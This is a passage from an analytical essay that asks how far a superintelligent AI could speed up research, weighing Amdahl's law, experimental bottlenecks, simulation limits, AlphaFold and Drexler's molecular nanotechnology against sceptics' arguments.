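Many of these limits lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In an essay summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic and social transformation to happen "on the timescale of decades", even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

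This argument is strong for wide use but weaker for the other senses of "solving" a technology. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a treatment does not delay its discovery. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged in May 2026 that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Anyone who can build and use an invention alone need not wait either. AI could also shorten some of the delays by redesigning the factory or running it without staff to retrain, though the factory would still need a licence.

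Their forecast of decades partly reflects doubts about superintelligence itself. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, they regard the concept as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Someone who finds it coherent can still accept their account of adoption, but has less reason to accept their timescale.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI will speed up research at all. They worry that AI makes papers easier to produce without making breakthroughs easier, and that scientists who misuse AI tools publish more errors. These are reasonable concerns about present systems, but they apply less to a machine that would understand its tools better than any scientist.

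### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that work that has to run in sequence limits how much a computer gains from extra processors. The same reasoning implies a limit on how much faster thinking can speed up research.

Suppose a machine does a share $p$ of a job $s$ times as fast. That part now takes $p/s$ of the original time, while the rest still takes $1-p$. The whole job speeds up by a factor of

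$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, $p$ is 0.9. Making the thinking 100 times as fast cuts the nine years to about 33 days. The project still takes about thirteen months, so it is 9.2 times as fast overall. With infinitely fast thinking, $p/s$ falls to zero but the year of waiting remains, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.1, or ten.

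| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The three positions on speed therefore imply different amounts of unavoidable waiting. A compressed century is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time research takes now. Doing thirty years of work in one month is a 360-fold speed-up, so those thirty years could include at most one month of waiting. If waiting takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast thinker could only double the pace.

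### Whether the slow share is fixed

People who expect rapid progress reply that $p$ describes how humans do the job now. A more capable mind might choose more informative experiments or find a route that needs fewer of them. Avoiding half the waiting in the ten-year project would raise the upper limit on the speedup from ten to twenty, and avoiding nine-tenths would raise it to a hundred.

In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley to argue that intelligence needs fast, clear feedback from the world. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights', but the full-size aircraft he developed from smaller models fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. The story also supports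 the opposing view, because the Wrights found a way to get feedback sooner. They had been building about one glider a year, and the tunnel let them compare many shapes within a couple of months.

Sceptics answer that some tests have no adequate substitute. The Wrights still had to fly their aircraft, and a quick medical test can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. A clinical trial then found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. A better reasoner might have suspected this, but somebody would still have had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to confirm it. So $p$ can rise with intelligence, but in medicine it is unlikely to reach 1.

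Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. An AI workforce that could not develop one drug any faster might still develop a thousand at once. This would increase total progress but would not help a patient waiting for a particular drug.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same mathematics to model people who direct AI systems. Each task consists of many small decisions. The AI can make the routine ones, but it cannot reliably guess what the person wants on novel ones, so the person has to specify the answer. The person also has to check the AI's work and correct its mistakes. If a constant share of decisions is novel, a task twice as large needs about twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision,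 but human effort still grows with the size of the task until the AI can do all of it unaided.

Even small error rates make checking important. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, and at 95% it almost never does.

Liang then applies the model to Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Liang assumes that about 90% of scientific work is routine, such as screening compounds and analysing data, and that the other 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the last. Extra AI systems can share the routine work but cannot shorten the chain, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. Liang concludes that this explains why Amodei's estimate is 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months.

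The agreement with Amodei is weak evidence, because Liang assumes the 90% figure without measuring it. A figure of 80% would have limited the overall speed-up to fivefold, and 95% to twentyfold. Liang also calls a tenfold speed-up of the routine work plausible, but that would make research as a whole only 5.3 times as fast, so a century of progress would take about 19 years.

Liang and Kelly also disagree about which part of research is slow. Kelly believes experiments hold back thinking, while in Liang's model experimental work speeds up and human insight becomes the bottleneck. That model sensibly describes AI systems that depend on people for new ideas, but it leaves out fully autonomous AI and sets no limit on a machine that has the ideas itself. Liang says a system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. The model also omits clinical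 trials and other physical delays, which Liang says would add to the time. As Kelly argues, these delays would be the main obstacle for a superintelligence.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked with Bloom on the research into ideas getting harder to find, uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit total output, as a shortage of wheels would limit a car factory even if its engines were free.

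The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how serious this problem is. When it is 0.5, the general formula for research effort becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{0.3/P + 0.7/C}$$

where $C$ is again thinking and $P$ physical inputs. If $P$ stays at 1, this is Amdahl's law with $p$ equal to 0.7, which explains the 3.3-fold limit on research effort.

Weak links need not slow progress permanently. Jones himself thinks machines might eventually produce ideas without human help, and that growth could then speed up greatly. The table for Amdahl's law shows why the gains might come late. Speeding up half of the work can at most double the pace, while speeding up 90% can make it at most ten times as fast, and speeding up 99% at most a hundred times. A long period of disappointing results could therefore end abruptly when machines learn to do the last few tasks, provided none of those tasks involves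 unavoidable waiting.

### Automating research or everything else

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research contributes less to economic progress than AI company leaders assume. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development (R&D) and another 0.2 to public R&D, together roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

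If AI made the contribution of R&D ten times as large and changed nothing else, growth would be about 5.5% a year by these figures. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but only about three times the earlier rate. Automating ordinary work would affect much more of the economy, since the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour.

Epoch AI also doubts that machines will automate science first. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. Only one of the five most important tasks is among them. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples, using laboratory equipment and directing studies. Epoch AI expects AI to take over many routine jobs before it can do all of this.

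The estimate that R&D explains only a fifth of growth probably understates the importance of research. Economists count a company's purchase of a computer as investment in equipment, although the computer exists because of decades of research. Economic value is also a poor measure of whether a technology exists. A cure for a rare cancer would be a great scientific success but would hardly change national output.

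The argument still weakens the idea of a brilliant machine that works in isolation. Epoch AI expects that even after AI takes over research, it will speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Nobody knows whether that figure holds for laboratories, but if it applied to thinking and equipment in the research formula, and equipment did not increase, research effort could rise at most about 17-fold. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, that maximum would make progress about eight times as fast, even before ideas got harder to find.

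### What the Manhattan Project cost

Sceptics' favourite historical example is the atomic bomb. According to Mukunda's column, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the Los Alamos laboratory, where Robert Oppenheimer and other leading physicists designed the weapon, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary but that there would have been no bomb with "only scientists".

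On these figures, a machine that did all the work of Los Alamos for free would have saved 4% of the money, because even a brilliant design needed an enormous amount of industry to produce. The percentage does not directly measure how much time the machine would have saved, since the laboratory and the plants worked in parallel and a cheap step can take longer than an expensive one.

The two atomic bomb designs give mixed support for this view. The uranium bomb was complete except for its uranium by early May 1945, and the last of the uranium parts were ready only in late July. A faster designer could not have delivered this bomb sooner without also speeding up the plants that produced the uranium. Design caused much more of the delay for the plutonium bomb. The laboratory abandoned its first design in the summer of 1944 because plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, and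 it then spent about a year developing a more complicated one. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of the problem in 1943, so better reasoning might have saved some of that year.

Better reasoning might also have made the plants cheaper or quicker to build. The project built facilities for three different ways of enriching uranium, partly because nobody could be sure which would work, so some of the 80% was spent because of that uncertainty. A superintelligence might have chosen the best method at the start, but it would still have needed to build a plant.

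### How much faster sceptics expect progress to be

Few of these authors give a number, and those who do are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Author | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Kelly, on The Technium | Significantly faster discovery, but no instant results within the first year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic and social transformation over decades |
| Liang | Up to about ten times faster progress in science; large but not explosive economic growth |
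| Epoch AI | Economic growth perhaps ten times today's rate or higher, after broad automation |
| Mukunda, in The Korea Times | Rapid gains in mathematics, and perhaps little beyond it |

The economist Daron Acemoglu gives the lowest estimate. According to Liang, Acemoglu expects AI to add between 0.53% and 0.66% to total productivity over a decade, less than American productivity normally gains in a year. But he assumes that AI can profitably automate only about 4.6% of tasks, and he leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science. His forecast is for limited systems, so it is not evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

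None of these authors calculates a small speed-up for a machine that can do every kind of work, including building and running laboratories. Epoch AI comes closest to considering such a machine, and its estimate of tenfold growth is similar to the speed-up in the compressed century. The case for a modest effect is therefore strongest while AI still depends on people for essential tasks. Once AI no longer needs them, the case rests on physical steps that nobody can shorten, and Kelly does not estimate what share of research these take up.

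## What can be worked out without new experiments

The share of research taken up by physical steps depends partly on how many experiments a good enough reasoner could skip. A result that can be calculated or inferred from existing data needs no laboratory time. People who expect a true AI to solve long-standing technological problems in days to months must assume that most results are of this kind, while sceptics must assume that many important ones are not.

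### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they list six limits that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal outruns light, and computation has a minimum energy cost and a maximum speed |
| Real time | An event that nobody can simulate precisely enough takes as long as it takes |
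| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make, and making the others takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and instruments are imprecise, which limits both prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computing than anyone could supply |
| Logic | No method can settle every mathematical question |

They warn that it is hard to predict from the list whether a superintelligence could achieve any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. No known law of physics prevents a seventy-year-old's body from working like a thirty-year-old's, but we can't infer from this how many trials it would take to learn how to achieve it.

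The limits from physics and logic are far from constraining most engineering. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and today's chips use thousands of times more. Some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, but a magnet designer will probably never need to prove one. The limit on physical manipulation mostly affects building things, so how much a machine could work out in advance depends on the other three limits.

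### Chaos and forecast horizons

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and starts at 1/32 of the largest error that would still leave the forecast useful. After five doublings, or ten days, the forecast is worthless. If better instruments make the starting error a thousand times smaller, the forecast lasts about ten doublings longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. A thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore buys only about twenty more days. In general,

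$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $T$ is how long the forecast stays useful, $\tau$ (tau) is the doubling time, $\varepsilon$ is the starting error and $\Delta$ is the largest tolerable error. To forecast the weather a year ahead, the starting error would have to be about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerable one, which no instrument could achieve. A cleverer forecaster might get more out of each reading but would face the same doubling.

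The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Errors in small eddies grow within hours and then spread to larger eddies, so meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to technology than these numbers suggest, because engineers often need only averages. The pressure of a gas on its container is easy to calculate, even though nobody can follow each molecule. People can also correct errors as they arise. A cyclist stays upright without predicting the bicycle's wobble a minute ahead, and the control system of a fusion experiment adjusts its magnets many times a second instead of forecasting the plasma's every movement. But averages can be hard to calculate too. How fast a plasma loses heat depends on its turbulence, and physicists planning a new reactor still rely heavily on measurements from earlier machines.

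### What simulation costs

Even without chaos, a calculation can require too much computing. Physicists have had the equations that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, but the computing needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists who want high accuracy often use an approximation called coupled cluster. The computing needed for its most popular form grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, so a molecule twice as large needs 128 times as much. With a million times more computing, a chemist could handle a system only about seven times larger.

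| Type of calculation | How the cost grows | What a million times more computing buys |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms treated as balls on springs | Roughly in proportion to size | A system about a million times larger |
| Density functional theory, a common quantum method | Third power of size | A system 100 times larger |
| Coupled cluster | Seventh power of size | A system about 7 times larger |
| Exact solution, if each added particle doubles the cost | Exponentially | 20 more particles |

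The methods that need less computation leave things out, so they are sometimes wrong. Chemists avoid some of these errors by running accurate calculations on small pieces of a system and training a machine-learning model to imitate the results. The trained model takes little more computation than the balls on springs. A superintelligence would presumably find better shortcuts, but someone would still have to check them against real molecules wherever no accurate calculation was possible.

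Simulations are also limited in how much time they can cover. A simulation of moving atoms advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so one second takes about 5 × 10^14 steps. The fastest special-purpose computers run roughly a million steps a second for a small protein. At that speed, simulating one second of the protein's motion takes about 16 years, far longer than the experiment would take. Extra processors help to simulate a larger system but do much less to lengthen the time covered, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

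### Ways round the worst case

Genewein and colleagues point out that many complexity limits are worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing. The classic example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Sixty cities have about as many possible routes as the observable universe has atoms, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every map. But in 2006, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Approximate methods can handle millions of points if a route one or two per cent too long is acceptable.

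Designers can also choose problems that they know how to solve. A programmer can write a loop that obviously stops, such as one that counts down to zero, even though no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a superintelligence could design a machine from materials and shapes whose behaviour it could calculate. The machine might perform a little worse than the best possible one, but it would need fewer prototypes.

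Medical researchers have much less freedom than engineers to choose systems that are easy to predict. A treatment has to work in the human body as it is, and nobody designed the body to be predictable. The same AI should therefore be able to replace more experiments with reasoning in engineering than in the treatment of ageing.

### Lawrence and Sotala on the limits of prediction

In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that intelligence must have an upper limit because prediction does. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting their consequences, he writes, but the computation needed to simulate a complex world exactly grows exponentially, so any reasoner has to use simplified models. These differ from the world in unknown ways, and the errors accumulate until the future becomes "too misty to compute", after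 which more computing power doesn't help. Lawrence compares this to machine tools, which long ago became more precise than any human hand but can never be infinitely precise.

Bostrom thinks the ceiling is far above present human intelligence, and Lawrence tends to agree, though he expects the results to be less unimaginable than Bostrom suggests. He notes that computers already predict the weather far better than people can, and nobody finds that hard to imagine. His argument is strong against a machine that plans decades of history in advance, but weaker against one that designs a battery, because that mostly requires predictions about materials under controlled conditions.

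Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), replies that prediction may have limits without humans being close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece leaving the European Union. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone would get roughly those scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, which corresponds to a probability of 81%, although the questions had changed and may have been easier.

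Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. In the weather example, tripling a ten-day horizon requires measurements that are a thousand times better. The superforecasters had no such advantage, since they mostly read the same public news as everyone else, so the other forecasters must have been well short of the limit.

Sotala also repeats the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who could read classified material. He warns that the claim comes from what an unnamed participant told a journalist, and that the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

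However, in a separate study that ran for many years, Tetlock, who led the project, found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts. There does seem to be a limit to how far ahead people can forecast, but this can't show whether a better reasoner would have the same limit.

An earlier draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives two further reasons to think that people are not near the ceiling. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and use slow neurons. It would be a strange coincidence if these constraints stopped evolution exactly where more intelligence stops being useful. Greater ability also keeps bringing rewards at the top of the human range. In a long-running American study of gifted children, 7.5% of those in the top quarter of the top 1% later earned patents,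 compared with 19% of a group selected at about one in 10,000. Some of this difference may come from better schools and jobs, and a patent is a weak measure of progress on a hard problem. Still, the figures give no reason to think that returns to ability run out at the human level.

Sotala also argues that some subjects can be learnt with little new contact with the world. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and then checking, which gives them feedback without playing a game. An AI could do the same with published experiments by predicting each result before reading it. Sotala thinks mathematics, software security and much of social behaviour could be learnt this way, but that physics would probably need new experiments. He suggests that an AI could gain enough power from the easier fields alone. That may be true of an AI whose only goal is power, but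 a fusion plant depends on physics, so building one would probably still require new experiments.

The draft concludes that superhuman capability within days or weeks remains plausible, because Sotala found no practical lower bound on how long it would take. Failing to find a lower bound is weak evidence that progress would be fast. The abstract of the revised version leaves out that conclusion and claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, which his evidence supports much better.

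### What AlphaFold shows about existing data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

The fairest test of AlphaFold's predictions was a 2020 contest in which the organisers released the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. With the worst-fitting 5% of each chain left out, AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, though the program gave only about a third of them a high confidence score.

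AlphaFold predicts protein structures without simulating how proteins fold. In simplified models, finding a protein chain's lowest-energy shape is intractable in the worst case. But evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not the worst case, and AlphaFold only had to learn their regularities.

It learned them from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven. It also used enormous databases of related sequences from different species, because two positions in a chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

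Both sides of the argument about speed can cite AlphaFold. Those who think progress depends mostly on reasoning can point out that the program produced over 1,000 predictions for every measured structure. OpenFold, a later rebuild of the program, came close to full accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set. A better method might therefore have succeeded years earlier, although many of the sequences it also needed were not yet available.

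Sceptics can answer that people had to measure thousands of proteins before any program could predict the rest. Few fields have so much clean data in one format about one well-defined question. There is no comparable archive of, say, how individual people responded to treatments for ageing.

AlphaFold also leaves much of biology unsettled. It usually gives one shape for a protein that may switch between several, and it was not built to predict how a protein folds into its shape. It is unreliable for predicting the effect of a single mutation and for the many stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. A later version also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, but a drug that binds well can still fail because it poisons the liver, or because the protein had little to do with the disease. In 2023 a team led by Thomas Terwilliger compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data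 and found mistakes even in parts predicted with very high confidence. The team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

The sceptics are right that AlphaFold could not have been built without measured protein structures. But most of its good predictions are for proteins whose structures nobody has measured, which counts against the stronger claim that each new answer needs its own experiment.

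### The experimental bottleneck

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defends a version of that stronger claim. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, follows Francis Bacon and Karl Popper in treating a scientific proposition as knowledge only once it has passed an experimental test. A superintelligence would have to form hypotheses from existing concepts and wait for experiments to test them, and most would fail.

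Luuk's example is Archimedes, whom he considers as brilliant as Einstein. If discovering relativity was step 1,000 in the growth of knowledge, Luuk puts Archimedes at about step 150 and Einstein at 950. Archimedes could not have closed that gap in a lifetime with any amount of intelligence, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, accurate planetary observations and the experiments on light that preceded relativity.

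Half of this list weakens the argument, because a sufficiently fast Archimedes could have invented algebraic notation and calculus by thought alone. He would still have needed experiments to get the measurements of light. A modern AI would start with those measurements, so the useful question is how many more it would need.

Luuk cites the Higgs boson in reply to people who think reasoning alone could be enough. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. But confirmation can be quick. In 1846 Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the night they received his letter. The difference in speed came from the equipment available. The rule that knowledge requires an experiment can't explain it, because both predictions needed confirmation.

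Luuk also mentions that there are about 10^33 potentially interesting drug-like molecules, each of which would take days or weeks to make. Ideally, 110 yes-or-no tests could single out one of them. Real tests are far less efficient, but the size of a search space still doesn't determine how many experiments a search needs.

Luuk tests his argument with a computer model in which a researcher chooses hypotheses to test one at a time. With probability $\beta$ the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. If a share $r$ of the hypotheses would turn out to be productive, a superintelligence finds the next productive one faster than an ordinary researcher by a factor of

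$$M = \frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\,r}{\beta_0 + (1-\beta_0)\,r}$$

where $\beta_1$ describes the superintelligence and $\beta_0$ the ordinary researcher. Luuk sets these at 0.9 and 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches nine but never exceeds it. In Luuk's simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

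This limit of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers without measuring them. If ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis only 1% of the time, the limit would be 90. In the scenario meant to represent physical research, each test took 100 units of time and a perfect chooser finished in 902, or about nine tests. If a test took a month, a perfect chooser would need nine months, while an ordinary researcher in the same model would need about seven years.

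Experiments in the model are also less informative than they often are in practice. Each test settles one hypothesis and gives no evidence about the others, and tests can only be run one at a time. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. A better reasoner would save experiments mainly in these two ways, so the model can't show how large the saving would be.

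Luuk's most persuasive point is that discoveries build on one another. In his model, researchers can't test some hypotheses until they have confirmed others, so some steps must be done in order. A good enough reasoner might skip some of the confirmations by assuming that its predictions are correct and testing only the final product. With ten predictions in a row, this works about 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable, and 60% of the time if each is 95% reliable. At 70% reliability, it works only 3% of the time, and the reasoner would do better to test along the way.

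Luuk's argument therefore shows that some experiments are necessary, but it doesn't show that many are. Few people who expect rapid progress deny that some are needed. Even Yudkowsky's protein scheme includes waiting for laboratory work.

### Evidence that would settle the point

Both sides make claims about how well a capable reasoner could predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Researchers could measure this by extending the protein contest to other fields, with AI systems submitting sealed predictions for drug trials, new alloys or plasma experiments before the results came in. The most informative cases would be those least like anything in the training data, since AlphaFold's success with familiar kinds of protein doesn't show how well it would do on something unlike them.

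Laboratories could also give an AI and a human team the same unsolved problem and equipment, and count the experiments each needed to solve it. If the AI's count kept falling steeply as AI systems became more capable, the expectation of solutions within days to months would become much more plausible for problems whose individual experiments are short. If it levelled off at, say, a third of the human count, better reasoning would make research that consists mostly of waiting for experiments about three times as fast.

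## Molecular nanotechnology as the test case

When Yudkowsky describes what a superintelligence could do quickly, he usually ends with molecular nanotechnology, and critics who doubt such rapid progress have examined this example in unusual detail. Machines that build with single molecules might make almost any product cheaply, including copies of themselves. They would violate no known law of physics, and living cells already run on molecular machines such as the ribosome, which assembles proteins one amino acid at a time. The raw materials are common, so the main thing missing seems to be a design, which a better thinker might supply.

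### Drexler's nanofactory

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. *Nanosystems* describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors carry molecules to tiny computer-controlled arms, which press them together so that they bond in chosen places. Larger arms join these parts into bigger ones, until the product is large enough for a person to pick up. Drexler calls the bonding step mechanosynthesis. It differs from ordinary chemistry, in which molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react wherever they happen to collide. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists a simple fuel such as natural gas or propane as the main input, along with electricity and cooling.

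Drexler expected these factories to be very productive because smaller machines can repeat a movement more often. If a metre-long arm completes one movement a second, an arm a millionth of that length, with its tip moving at the same speed, would complete a million.

Even so, a single arm would make almost nothing. If each arm adds two carbon atoms a million times a second, making a kilogram in an hour takes about seven million billion arms. Nobody could build that many one by one, so the proposal depends on machines that make more machines. Starting from one arm, 53 doublings would be enough, which would take less than two months at one doubling a day. How soon the technology arrives therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to get the first self-copying system to work.

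### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. He reasoned that a machine would need a separate finger to control each atom near the point of reaction. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler cofounded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

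The two men continued the argument in four letters, published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that no living thing can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. He argued that holding two molecules in exactly the right position would speed up the reaction between them, and that keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react,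 but usually not in the way the designer wanted. He thought the reactions that would work reliably must make "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. His objection about the list of usable reactions is more serious. Whether a reaction works under mechanical control depends on the particular molecules, and neither man could point to a long list of tested reactions. If many reactions work, a superintelligence could choose among many possible designs and use those it understood best, but if very few do, there may be no workable design to find, however fast it searches.

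### The 2006 review

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. A National Research Council committee took up the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American government's nanotechnology programme. The committee considered self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, and then the broader idea of factories that build with molecular precision.

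According to the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices, but errors become more likely as products become more complex. In a product with a million parts, even a one-in-a-million chance of error in each part would spoil almost two-thirds of the output. Drexler proposes including spare parts so that a product can tolerate some faults. He also expects error rates as low as those of a computer's switches.

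In its concluding paragraph, which *molecular manufacturing* (2010) reprints, the committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such factories might do, but thought nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency, or the best way to develop them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. The committee was judging what people could predict in 2006, so its view doesn't settle what a much better reasoner could predict.

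At a National Academies meeting, David Berube suggested that people would need at least 50 years to develop molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*, which reports his estimate, calls it a guess like everyone else's.

### What researchers simulated and built

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) investigates what happened when researchers tried to carry out part of Drexler's programme. The title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny self-copying machines made of diamondoid, a stiff material whose carbon atoms form cages like those in diamond.

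In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build a nanofactory out of such materials. Their plan had four steps: place a few atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures, run many assembly tools at once, and then build the factory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on the project's publication list was theoretical.

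titotal describes one representative paper in detail. Its subject is a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leaves them there. In the simulations the tool was stable by itself, but two tools that met would fuse together. The carbon pair bonded easily to the surface. Pulling the tool away was harder, because it took less energy to tear the pair off again than to leave it behind. One version of the tool left the carbon in place in one simulated attempt out of five, and another version never did. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the better tool succeeded every time. titotal finds this hard to believe but admits to not knowing enough about the method to judge. So two simulations of the same simple step gave success rates of 20% and 100%, and nobody tested the tool to find out which was right.

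The project had only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had joined after writing a sceptical critique of the idea. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and spent ten months getting a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope scans the surface with a very sharp tip, and the tip kept losing its atomic shape. The team could restore it fairly easily on silicon, but diamond is so hard that they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. They turned to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch by force alone, but they never placed carbon atoms on diamond.

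Moriarty had also run into something like Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, and wrote that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. He told titotal that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers first arranged single atoms on a surface.

Other methods have produced more. titotal mentions a British team's molecular arm that moves cargo from one place to another, powered by chemical changes in the surrounding liquid. titotal also mentions DNA that folds into boxes and flasks. In late 2025 the company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms placed precisely in silicon. These are real achievements in controlling matter at this scale, but none is close to a machine that could build another machine.

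titotal guesses that a diamondoid nanofactory is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology no later than 2010.

The failure on diamond is good evidence that the work is hard, but weaker evidence about how long it must take, because one small team worked on the problem for less than a year and nobody knows how far a thousand well-funded teams would have got.

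### A million superintelligences

In the comments, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objects that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years, not how much progress humans ordinarily make. He and titotal exchange probabilities, which both describe as guesses.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
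| Is some self-copying machine possible that goes beyond living cells? | About 95%, for one dramatically more impressive | Above 95%, but perhaps only slightly more impressive |
| Could a million cooperating superintelligences build something like this within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

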